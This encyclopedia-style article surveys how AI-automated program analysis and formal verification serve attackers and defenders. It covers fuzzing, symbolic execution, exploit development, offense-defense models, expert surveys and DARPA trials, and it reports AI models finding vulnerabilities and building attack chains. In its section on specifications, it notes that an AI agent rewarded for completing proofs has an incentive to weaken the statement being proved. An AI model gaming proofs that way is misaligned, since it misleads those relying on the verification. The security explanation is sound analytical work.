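# Offensive Uses of AI-Automated Program Analysis and Formal Verification

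## How software is analyzed and proved correct, by attackers and defenders alike

Program analysis is any automated method of working out how software can behave. Formal verification is more demanding and requires a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Researchers developed both to make software more reliable, but analysis that helps a programmer find a mistake can also help an intruder find it, and authors of malicious code can use verification to prove that their code works as intended. Offensive use means using these methods to search other people's software for flaws, turn those flaws into working attacks, or make attack tools more dependable.

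Analyzing software and proving it correct was slow work for a small number of specialists until large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, made it much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Five days later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported five attack chains against widely used software such as browsers and operating systems. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the lower cost is disputed.

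### One flaw, and the words for it

Suppose a program receives messages over a network, each beginning with a number that gives its length. The program copies messages into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes. It checks the length before copying, but it rejects only messages longer than 80 bytes, when the limit should be 64. A message of 65 to 80 bytes therefore passes the check and overflows the buffer into memory that the program uses for something else.

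That is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. NIST's *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, also defines the term by what an attacker could do with the weakness. If every message came from another part of the same program, which never sent more than 40 bytes, the check would still be wrong, but nobody outside could take advantage of it, so it would be a bug but not a vulnerability. The line between the two is blurry in practice. On its public dashboard of reported flaws, Anthropic counts as valid some real bugs that maintainers will probably leave unfixed, because the code is hard to reach or because the project never meant to defend against that kind of attack. Raw counts of AI-found flaws are therefore higher than the number an attacker could use.

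A 65-byte message might crash the program, or it might overwrite a byte that nothing uses and have no visible effect. Many crashes have no security consequence, and some serious vulnerabilities never cause a crash.

### Finding the flaw

Static analysis examines code without running it. A simple static analyzer would compare the 80 in the check with the 64 in the buffer's declaration and print a warning. It can cover a very large program, but only by approximating. It might print the same warning even if no message ever exceeded 40 bytes, and it might miss the flaw if the length reached the copy indirectly. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes false alarms and missed flaws as the usual drawbacks of simple pattern matching.

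Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. How well it works on the example depends on how the message stores its length. If the length is stored in one byte, 16 of the 256 possible values overflow the buffer, so random guessing triggers the flaw about once in 16 tries. If it is stored in four bytes, only 16 of about 4.3 billion values do, so random guessing succeeds about once in 268 million tries, or roughly once every three days at a thousand runs a second. Practical fuzzers do better by keeping inputs that reach new code and varying them. Since an overflow may have no visible effect, testers also tend to build the program with extra checks that stop it at the first write outside a buffer.

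A fuzzer needs a program to run, but the copying code may sit in a library that does nothing until another program calls it. A harness is a small program that sets up a piece of code so that a tool can test or analyze it. Here it would be a few lines that pass the fuzzer's generated bytes to the copying function as if they had come from the network. Writing harnesses used to take an engineer who understood the library. CSET describes LLM agents that now write harnesses, run the fuzzer, interpret the results and propose fixes.

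Symbolic execution follows a program's paths with unknowns in place of inputs, using algebra instead of guessing. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) lists what the tool tracks along each path: the next statement, the contents of each variable as an expression over the unknowns, and the conditions an input must satisfy to follow that path. At every branch the path splits in two, and each new path gains a condition.

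In the example, call the length *n*, a whole number from zero up. The check splits the program into a path where *n* > 80, which rejects the message, and a path where *n* ≤ 80, which copies it. On the copying path the tool adds the bad outcome, *n* > 64, and passes everything to a constraint solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that there are none. The question is:

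*n* ≤ 80 and *n* > 64?

The solver returns 65, though any number up to 80 would have worked. Such a value is called a witness to the flaw, meaning a concrete input that anyone can run to confirm it. The number of possible lengths no longer matters, whether it is 256 or 4.3 billion.

Now the programmer corrects the check to 64, and the question becomes:

*n* ≤ 64 and *n* > 64?

The solver reports that no such number exists. Because this result covers every possible length, it proves that this copy never writes past the end of this buffer. Even a million successful tests would only be evidence of that. The proof covers only this property, so the program might still accept messages from unauthorized senders or contain a faulty copy elsewhere.

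An attacker and a defender would submit the same formula to the solver. The defender, unlike the attacker, hopes the solver finds no number, but can use either result because a number shows what to fix. CSET similarly notes that defenders can use exploits to test whether a repair worked, and it warns against repairs that block one attack but leave the cause in place. For example, if the programmer had rejected only messages of exactly 65 bytes, the solver would have returned 66.

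An attacker needs only one useful witness, while a defender must show that none exists for every property that matters, everywhere in the code, and then get the corrected program onto the machines that run it. But a defender can permanently rule out a whole class of attacks with a proof, and an attacker can do nothing comparable.

### From a witness to an exploit

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a specific effect, such as reading a secret or running the attacker's own instructions. The number 65 shows only that a message can write one byte past the end of the buffer. To build an exploit, an attacker would still have to find out what lies in memory beyond the buffer, whether changing it achieves anything, and whether the program keeps running afterwards. Even the longest message that the faulty check accepts overruns the buffer by only 16 bytes.

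Modern systems may shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts or restrict where a running program can jump. CSET points out that these defenses constrain an exploit at run time but do not appear in the vulnerable code, so reading the code is not enough to tell whether an exploit is possible.

Security researchers call what the attacker is doing here *programming the weird machine*. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) recounts a precise definition by the researcher Thomas Dullien. A programmer has in mind a machine with certain intended states. The real program may be able to enter a state that matches none of them, called a weird state, and the weird machine is everything that can be computed from there. In the example, every intended state has at most 64 bytes in the buffer, so the 65th byte produces a weird state. A witness shows that such a state is reachable.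 To build an exploit, the attacker has to find out whether any computation available from that state is useful to them, and sometimes the only possible result is a crash.

CSET thought LLMs were unreliable at this harder step, especially for memory flaws like the one in the example. The multi-step exploits that Anthropic reported in October 2026 have made that view outdated.

### What a proof rests on

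Every proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. "Never write outside the buffer" is a short one. A fuller specification for the example would require the program to store exactly the message that arrived, for every length up to 64, and to reject anything longer. The fuller specification implies the shorter one. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof of this fuller kind, and its makers note that the proof also rules out buffer overflows and several other common errors.

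Fuller specifications usually need more than a solver. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how tools that support a wider range of mathematics are more general but harder to automate and use. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are among the more general tools. A person or an LLM writes the argument step by step in a formal language, and a small program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits LLMs unusually well, because if a model invents a bogus step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

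The checker cannot verify the proof's assumptions, which are called its trusted base. Even the one-line proof about the corrected program assumes that the compiler translated the check faithfully, that the processor compares numbers correctly, that the solver has no bugs, and that the formula describes the actual program. If the program stored lengths in a format that allows negative numbers, while the formula assumed *n* was zero or more, the proof would be valid, but for a slightly different program.

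For a real system, the list of assumptions is longer but still finite, which is much of the appeal. The assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the correctness of about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code, and hardware that works to its specification. It advises worried readers to focus on these assumptions, not on the proof. The list can be shortened by proving properties of the compiled program, the form the processor runs, so that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Leip (2026) reported such a proof in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Because so much depends on what is assumed, a buyer learns little from the label "formally verified" alone. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by it, and that verified systems can still have bugs.

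### The classic limits, and which of them language models ease

The example has one check and two paths. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) shows that each further independent condition doubles the number of paths, so *n* conditions give up to 2ⁿ paths, and thirty can give more than a billion. A loop whose length depends on the input may have no upper limit. Tools cut loops off after some number of rounds, so they miss any flaw that appears later. Another remedy is concolic execution, which runs the program on a real input, records the conditions that this run satisfied, then flips one of them and solves for a new input. This is much faster, but it misses paths. Baldoni and colleagues cite one tool in which over 60% of the new inputs followed a different path from the one predicted.

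Analyzing software is difficult in theory as well as in practice. No algorithm can decide every interesting property of every program, and CSET observes that AI does not change this. LLMs can still choose where to look, since most newly found flaws are variations on known patterns.

A second limit is that a symbolic tool must also model everything outside the program that affects it. The example gets its messages through the operating system, so the tool needs formulas describing what the operating system might deliver. Engineers have traditionally written these models by hand for files, networks and devices. Some arithmetic is also hard for solvers. Luo, Zhao and colleagues mention in *Agentic Concolic Execution* that one version of KLEE, an established tool, took more than ten months of work to handle decimal fractions as computers store them.

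They gave these jobs to LLM agents instead. One agent reads the code that a run executed and summarizes the conditions, in plain English where that is simplest. Another solves them, using a conventional solver when useful. Their prototype covered more than twice as much code as KLEE and similar tools. LLMs make mistakes, but the system runs each proposed input to see which path it takes, so a wrong guess mostly wastes time.

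Specification is the limit on formal verification that has eased least. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to stating the right property about a faithful model of the code. A true specification can be worthless if it assumes away the bug. If someone proving the original, faulty program safe assumed that no message exceeds 64 bytes, the proof would go through with the 80 still in place. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, preparing the definitions and theorem statements for people to audit took more human effort than the proofs, which fits their account.

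One option is to reuse an existing specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for 123 libraries started from 239 existing fuzz-test entry points and established that the compiled programs would exit normally for inputs under 64 MB in a modeled environment. A normal exit is a valuable property to prove, but it is also about the easiest to specify. If the corrected program safely copied each message into the wrong customer's account, it would not crash, and the solver would still find no overflow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such flaws, which break unwritten rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

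LLMs help most where a quick mechanical test, either running the input or running the proof checker, catches their errors. No comparable test exists for whether a specification matches what people intended. This affects defenders more than attackers, because an attacker who has an input that triggers the bug doesn't need a specification.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how the people, computing and time needed for a successful attack compare with those needed to prevent one. In the example, the attacker must find the flaw, get from 65 to a working exploit, and reach a machine that runs the program. The defender must find the flaw, change one number, check the change and install it everywhere.

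If AI makes attacks and prevention both ten times cheaper, the ratio between their costs stays the same, but harm can still rise. For example, someone whose data is worth $5,000 to a thief is safe while an attack costs $20,000. Once an attack costs $2,000, they are safe only if they adopt the cheaper protection.

Cost is one measure of whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Speed is another, because an attack succeeds only where it arrives before the fix. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that teams can now easily run the search for flaws in parallel, and that the bottleneck has moved to confirming, ranking and patching what they find. If that holds generally, defenders could spend as much as attackers and still patch many machines too late. The third measure is who can take part. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like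 seL4's, and skilled exploit writers are scarce too. A tool that replaces scarce skill favors whichever side was short of it. The three measures can conflict, since AI might make defense cheaper overall while giving many more people the means to attack.

The evidence comes from theoretical models, expert judgment, records of defense research programs, controlled experiments, tests of AI models, public documents on offensive code, data on real vulnerabilities and attacks, and the history of attempts to control such tools. Experiments can measure the resources a method requires fairly well but reveal little about who would use it. Field data show who attacks and how fast, but other changes in the same months also affect those data.

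## Theoretical models and expert judgment on who gains

Defenders search their own software for flaws because attackers cannot use a flaw that has been fixed. How much this helps depends on how many flaws are left. If a program contains ten thousand and a year's work removes fifty, an attacker who starts looking the next day will find one almost as easily as before. Security researchers began modeling this problem in the early 2000s, and much of the disagreement about AI rests on assumptions that were already in dispute then.

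### Whether searching uses up the flaws

If searching depletes the supply of flaws, reports of new ones in a given version of a program should slow down as that version ages. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) found no convincing slowdown for the operating systems Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did slow for Red Hat 6.2, but there were other possible causes. The data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Discussing this result, the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) offered a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code, which implies about 10,000 in a product with 30 million lines.

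Publishing a fix does some harm, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack machines that have not updated. Suppose that publishing a certain flaw leads to 100 break-ins on those machines, while an attacker who discovered it in secret would cause 1,000. Finding and publishing the flaw then reduces harm only if an attacker would otherwise have had more than a 10% chance of finding it. The more flaws there are, the less likely two searchers are to find the same one.

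Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* gives some evidence of how often different groups find the same flaws. It describes a study that compared a private stockpile of flaws with discoveries made elsewhere. Outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year, and 40% over the full 14 years of data. With the made-up break-in numbers above, publishing would not be worthwhile over one year but would be over fourteen.

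Later work on depletion is mixed. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* did find signs of depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Ozment then added a note that in a larger data set, the depletion started later and was slower. *Software Security Economics* found no evidence of falling fix rates in three other systems, although the gaps between fixes tended very roughly to lengthen.

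All of this work relies on flaw reports that do not record how many people were looking, for how long or how skillfully. A steady rate of reports could therefore mean a practically endless supply of flaws, or a shrinking supply and a growing number of searchers. AI increases the amount of searching so much that past data are a poor guide to whether the flaws would run out.

### When both sides search harder

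Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extended the question from Rescorla's case, where defenders search for flaws, to what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They used contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into the attacker's chance of winning. In simple models of both software flaws and ground invasions, they found that growth in investment favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

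For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each independently find a share *p* of them, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − *p* of those, so the attacker is left with 100*p*(1 − *p*) unfixed flaws.

| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender also found and fixed | Attacker alone holds |
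|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |

When both sides are weak, better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws the defender has missed. The attacker's advantage peaks at one half. After that, the additional flaws the attacker finds are mostly ones the defender has already fixed. In War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the end point, at which the defender has found every discoverable flaw and left nothing to exploit.

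That end point is further off than it looks from the table, because an attacker needs only one of the nine remaining flaws. Even if both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. That chance falls to about 10% only when both find 99.9%.

The assumption that fixes take effect at once matters most. Suppose that a share *u* of machines has not installed the fixes. On those machines the attacker can also use the 100*p*² flaws that both sides found, so the average machine is open to 100[*p* − (1 − *u*)*p*²] flaws. With *u* at zero this is the earlier formula, and the peak is at *p* = one half. As *u* grows the peak moves to the right, and it reaches *p* = 1 when half the machines are unpatched. At that point the three rows of the table become 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5. Every improvement in searching that both sides share equally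 then leaves the average machine open to more flaws, so the phase that favors defenders never arrives. This still understates the risk, because fixes also reveal flaws that the attacker had not found.

The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently may also fail, since they may well find the same flaws if they use the same AI model. If the defender has already found nine in ten of the flaws the attacker finds, then at *p* = 0.5 the attacker alone holds 5 flaws instead of 25. If attackers instead concentrate on neglected code and the overlap is one in ten, they alone hold 45. The stockpile figures suggest that overlap was low when people did the searching. Shared AI tools could have raised it since, which would help defenders who patch quickly but do little for the rest.

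New code also adds vulnerabilities to the pool. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that if AI speeds up software development, there will be more systems to attack and more places to attack them. A program that changes every week may never get near the right-hand end of the curve. But before a release, only the developer has the new code (unless the project is open source) and no user is running it yet, so a fix made then takes effect at once.

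Attackers and defenders may also improve at different rates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis to organizations that are slow to upgrade, and warns that using AI in place of skilled labor could produce far more attacks. In the example, if the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender finds 10%, the attacker knows of 81 flaws that the defender has missed, which is far worse than any case in the table.

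### Faster searching, and searching that never runs dry

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model the rate of vulnerability discovery as *R* = *Ct*^(−α), where *t* is the time spent searching in weeks, *C* is the initial rate, and α sets how quickly that rate falls. The total number of vulnerabilities found approaches a finite limit if α is above one and grows without limit if α is below one.

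Lohn and Jackson took the starting rate and α from earlier studies. A basic fuzzer starts at about 85 flaws a week with an α of around 3, so it would find about 43 flaws in total, 36 of them in the first 18 days. Participants in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, together start at only about 6 a week, but their α is 0.4. They still find more than one a week after a year and about one every two weeks after ten years. Lohn and Jackson also modeled two hypothetical AI systems. The first works like the participants but ten times faster, and the second has their starting rate and an α ten times smaller. The second would still be finding nearly five flaws a week after a decade.

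They concluded that speed helps defenders, who can fix most of what a fast tool can find before release. A tool that keeps finding new kinds of flaws might do more harm than good, because defenders would have to keep fixing released software while attackers had a growing number of flaws to choose from. They advised funders to favor speed over creativity.

This seems to contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argue that enough searching eventually favors the defender. The conclusions differ because an α below one amounts to assuming that the flaws never run out, at least over the period that matters. Lohn and Jackson accept that the real number is finite, but they saw no sign of human searchers reaching the limit. Their model also counts discoveries without recording who made them, so it cannot show how many flaws a defender found first. Their advice has probably come too late. The LLM systems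 that Anthropic describes can look for logic flaws that never cause a crash, so they are more like the people in a bug bounty program than like a fuzzer.

### The race after a flaw becomes public

Lohn and Jackson's other model covers the race between patching and exploitation. It applies to the 22% of flaws that become public before a patch exists; for the other 78%, defenders have a head start. For each flaw the model has three delays:

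- Developers write a patch. Half of the late patches arrive within about ten days, and a long tail takes months.
- Owners install it. Half the machines do so in the first 100 days, half of the remainder in the next 100, and so on.
- Attackers write an exploit. About half the flaws have one by day 50 and 62% by day 100.

A machine counts as exposed to a flaw if it has no patch and an exploit exists. Lohn and Jackson multiply the two probabilities, which assumes that quickly exploited flaws are no quicker to patch. They also ignore the time an exploit takes to spread, on the grounds that spreading is already fast. With the historical delays, exposure peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

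They then changed the delays. Their equations give these values for day 100:

| Change | Machines without the patch | Flaws with an exploit | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 50% | 62% | 31% |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Both written instantly | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Patches installed five times faster | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Exploits instant, patches installed five times faster | 15% | 100% | 15% |

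If AI makes writing exploits and writing patches equally instant, attackers gain the advantage, because defenders are held up by installing patches, and half the machines still lack the patch at day 100. In the CSET brief on the model, Lohn and Jackson describe the result as 30% more exposed systems than today, which is a relative increase from 37% to 50%. They also write that fivefold faster installation would cut exposure by 400%, which is impossible; exposure falls to roughly a quarter. CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, repeats both figures without mentioning that they apply only to the 22% of flaws with no patch at disclosure.

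The 30% also depends heavily on the assumption that instant exploit writing would produce an exploit for every flaw. Many flaws only allow a crash, and in the curve that Lohn and Jackson fitted to past data, the share of flaws with an exploit never rises above about 80%. If instant exploits stopped at that ceiling, exposure at day 100 would be 40%, hardly more than the 37% without any AI. Installation is important with or without the ceiling, since faster installation is the only change in the table that brings exposure close to 10%.

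The model's inputs come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, and both patching and exploitation have sped up since. The model also treats all machines alike, although many update themselves overnight and some never update. Lohn and Jackson present the numbers as a way to make people state their assumptions, which is the best use for them.

### Proof as a way out of the race

These models all describe a competition to find flaws, and a proof removes a whole class of flaws from it. Suppose that 70 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example are memory errors, and the defender repairs them all and proves that none remain. If each side then finds half of the other 30 flaws, the attacker alone knows of 7.5 on average, down from 25. Better attack tools would not help the attacker find memory errors, because the program has none. Lohn makes the same point about the far future, arguing that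 even superhuman attackers will have fewer ways in if AI lets defenders build more provably secure systems.

But an attacker facing the remaining 30 flaws is still almost certain to have at least one that no one else has. Proving most of a program safe therefore greatly hinders an attacker who needs several flaws that work together, but does little to stop one who needs only a single flaw of any kind. The benefit also depends on which component is proved. A proof about the component that isolates programs from each other, such as the seL4 kernel, limits what an intruder gains from flaws in everything else on the machine.

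Sceptics have three replies. The oldest is that formal verification costs too much. This objection has weakened the most, at least for simple properties, as the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries show.

Legacy systems are a harder problem. A proof about a new version doesn't protect anyone still running the old one, so proved software, like a patch, helps only once it is installed, which is slow. Replacing an old system usually costs more than patching it. Lohn and Jackson point out that some machines can't go offline regularly for updates and others may never take them, and these are often the machines that most need protection.

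Even if proofs took no effort and everyone installed the verified software, attackers could still target whatever the specification leaves out or assumes about the hardware. Lohn notes that hardware flaws are hard to patch, which makes them attractive to an attacker who has run out of software flaws. How useful a proof is therefore depends on whether the flaws it leaves are rarer or harder to use than the ones it removes. They probably are when the proof rules out memory errors, because those can give an attacker control of a whole machine. Nobody has good data for properties that are harder to state.

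### Nine arguments on each side

The models cover only part of an attack. For example, an intruder who can trick an employee into giving away a password may never need a software flaw. In a broader literature review, Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers.

| Why defenders might have the advantage | Why attackers might have the advantage |
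|---|---|
| They design and configure the systems under attack | They need only one success |
| They can limit the damage in advance, with backups and manual controls | They choose whom to attack |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose when |
| They can run powerful tools on site, while an intruder has to stay small or risk notice | They choose what to aim for |
| An attacker has to get past every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
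| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders have to keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk retaliation | The same mistake recurs in many programs |
| Most attacks are illegitimate, which limits who can carry them out | Many organizations depend on the same few components |

Lohn does not weight the arguments, so having nine on each side does not show that offense and defense are balanced. He examines how AI might strengthen or weaken each one. Some effects are fairly clear. If expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could configure their systems as well as large ones do, which would strengthen the first argument for defenders. Faster attacks would weaken the argument from time, though the slowest step would still limit the speed of a campaign. Replacing staff with software could remove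 the manual controls that now limit damage, since people may lose the skill to take over. Faster AI tools also do not help defenders who have to wait for approval to use them.

Like the 100-flaw example, other arguments could favor either side, depending on how much the attacker's and defender's findings overlap. Lohn imagines a defensive AI that finds and blocks a million attack methods and an attacking AI that finds a thousand. The attacker needs only one method that the defender missed. It could have one if both systems draw at random from the same large pool, but it has none if the defender finds everything the attacker finds. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for current models.

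Defenders can keep up with very large growth in attacks by adding layers of defense. If an attacker has to pass four independent layers, each of which stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. An attacker who uses AI to make ten times as many attempts gets ten times as many successes, and a fifth layer of the same quality cancels the gain. This works only if the layers are independent, and a stolen administrator's password may open several at once.

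Lohn finds the domain too varied for a single verdict and instead lists 44 ways AI might affect it. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, arguing that the balance between offense and defense has meaning only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. That seems right for measurement, but a government deciding how to spend its money still has to make some judgment about the average case.

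### What experts expect

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, published in June 2026 by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concludes that AI is likely to favor attackers in the near term and may favor defenders later. AI can easily reduce finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people to fewer, faster steps, but it can't easily do the same for checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches. Over the longer term, defenders could run flaw discovery, patching, formal verification and monitoring continuously, using knowledge of their own systems that no outsider can match.

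The document is a "rapid expert consultation", which the National Academies produce more quickly than their usual committee studies. Three people wrote it and are solely responsible for its content: Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University; Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research; and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They took advice from several outside specialists, and five reviewers commented on a draft. The reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final version. By design, the document contains no formal findings or recommendations. It therefore gives the considered opinion of three well-qualified people, not a consensus of the field.

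Their argument has the same structure as Lohn and Jackson's, with installation and coordination as the slow steps. The consultation does not test that argument, and it acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in attack or defense. In the Academies' news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), England called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" and said the task was to shorten the time before it arrives, but the consultation sets no firm date for its arrival. One author told ASU News, in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose first release the company limited because of its capabilities, appeared while the consultation was being drafted.

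The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed a larger group with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15. All the respondents were based in the US, and 87% had worked for the US government.

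Of the respondents who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions, 57% expect AI to tilt the offense-defense balance toward attackers. Only 42 people chose to answer those questions, so 57% is about 24 people. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, gave the number of respondents as 111 before reporting the percentage, so readers would naturally assume it applied to all 111. Even a random sample of 42 experts would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. This sample was not random, and the survey team warns that the survey's respondents probably include too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

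The same 42 respondents agreed much more about defense. Of these, 81% thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list, from finding flaws to responding to intrusions. The two answers are compatible, since defenders can improve a great deal and still fall behind. In written comments to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents tended to see the danger in AI exploiting ordinary weaknesses more efficiently, not in new kinds of attack. Several worried most about water utilities, rural power companies and other operators with little money for security.

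Opinion of this kind is useful evidence about mechanisms. People who have run security teams know what delays a patch, and the evidence is stronger when practitioners and academics separately name the same slow steps. Such opinion is much weaker evidence about the size of an effect or the date of a turning point, which none of them has observed. The two exercises are also not fully independent. The Academies published while the survey was still open, when people in the field were reading about the same few AI models, and respondents may have already heard the Academies' argument.

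## Defense research programs and competitions

Trials show how much of an attack or a repair a machine can do. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has held three large public trials. Two were contests between computers, and in the other, professional hackers attacked aircraft that ran verified software.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In capture the flag, a kind of hacking contest, every team receives the same flawed programs and tries to repair its own copies while breaking into everyone else's. In 2013, DARPA launched a version that computers played without human help. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records seven systems competing for nearly $4 million in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. They played 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

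Each system had to find flaws, write exploits and patch its own software. The contest used simplified programs and an operating system made for the event, so the results are a poor guide to how the systems would have done against ordinary computers.

The winner was Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that Mayhem used symbolic execution to search for flaws and led for most of the event, although it crashed more than halfway through. In *the only winning move*, the independent analyst fuzzyll (2016) found from the raw data that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. It still won, with 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036.

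The scoring partly explains this. According to Communications of the ACM, each system's score was multiplied by its availability, and less than 11% separated first place from last. A patch that broke a program or took it offline could therefore lose more points than the break-in it prevented would have, while a system that did nothing avoided that risk. Owners who put off updates because they can't take a machine offline face the same choice.

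DEF CON, the hacker convention that shared the venue, then let Mayhem compete against 14 human teams in its own tournament. Mayhem came last, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555, according to the organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). However, it finished only 1,321 points behind the team above it and pulled ahead of human teams several times during play.

DARPA's program manager, in DARPA (2016), called the Cyber Grand Challenge final "clear proof of principle" for automated defense at machine speed. That is fair if it means that one machine can find, exploit and patch a flaw without human help. The final was equally a proof of principle for automated attack. DARPA did not start a comparable contest until 2023.

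### Red teams against verified aircraft

DARPA started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) to find out whether formal verification could protect real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the time seemed right because the seL4 kernel had shown that software complex enough to be useful could now be verified, after decades in which nobody could do it.

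A "blue team" of formal methods researchers rebuilt the software of a hobbyist quadcopter and then of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A "red team" of hackers attacked the software before and after it was rebuilt. Most of these details come from *HACMS*, a case study by DARPA, which sponsored the work. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the attackers first got in.

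| Target | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, original software | Wi-Fi link | Took control of the aircraft |
| Little Bird, original software | Weak point at a USB port | Reached the flight-control computer |
| Little Bird, rebuilt | Six weeks to find a way in | Failed |
| Little Bird, rebuilt | A place inside the camera's part of the system | Could not get out of it |
| Little Bird, rebuilt, flying with two pilots | The same kind of foothold | Could not get out of it |

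The blue team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods. It also partitioned the mission computer, because in the original software an attacker who broke into one part could reach all the others. A careful redesign alone might have stopped some of the attacks, but the red team never attacked a version with the partitions and no proofs, so it is unclear how much the proofs added.

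The proofs did not cover all of the quadcopter's software, and about 20,000 lines of its code stayed unchanged. The camera ran on an ordinary Linux system. *SMACCM*, a timeline by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, describes that system as untrusted and provided for the red team to attack. Aviation Today quotes the project's leader as saying that hackers could still use the unprotected Wi-Fi to interrupt the camera. A surveillance drone may fail its mission if it loses its camera.

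The system was built to contain an intruder and did so, which also explains why two accounts of the flight test seem to conflict. DARPA writes that the red team failed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes attacks through rogue camera software and an infected USB stick that compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight.

DARPA goes further and says the intruders were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. That guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions and does not cover a jammed radio link or a faulty sensor. The unbroken record applies only to the finished product, because DARPA says earlier exercises exposed weaknesses that the blue team then corrected. The program's hackers also developed static analysis tools, based on formal methods, to examine the blue team's code.

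DARPA reports that it has applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that government, defense and commercial users have adopted them. The seL4 developers made their kernel open source in 2014. Gernot (2021) wrote on their mailing list that DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON in 2021 and invited attendees to attack it, and that none succeeded. This public challenge is weaker evidence of security than the six-week test, in which professionals had time to prepare.

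### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H, dropped the attacking half of the earlier contest. Each system examined real open-source software autonomously. It proved that it had found a flaw by submitting a witness, an input that makes the program crash or fail in some other visible way but is well short of an exploit.

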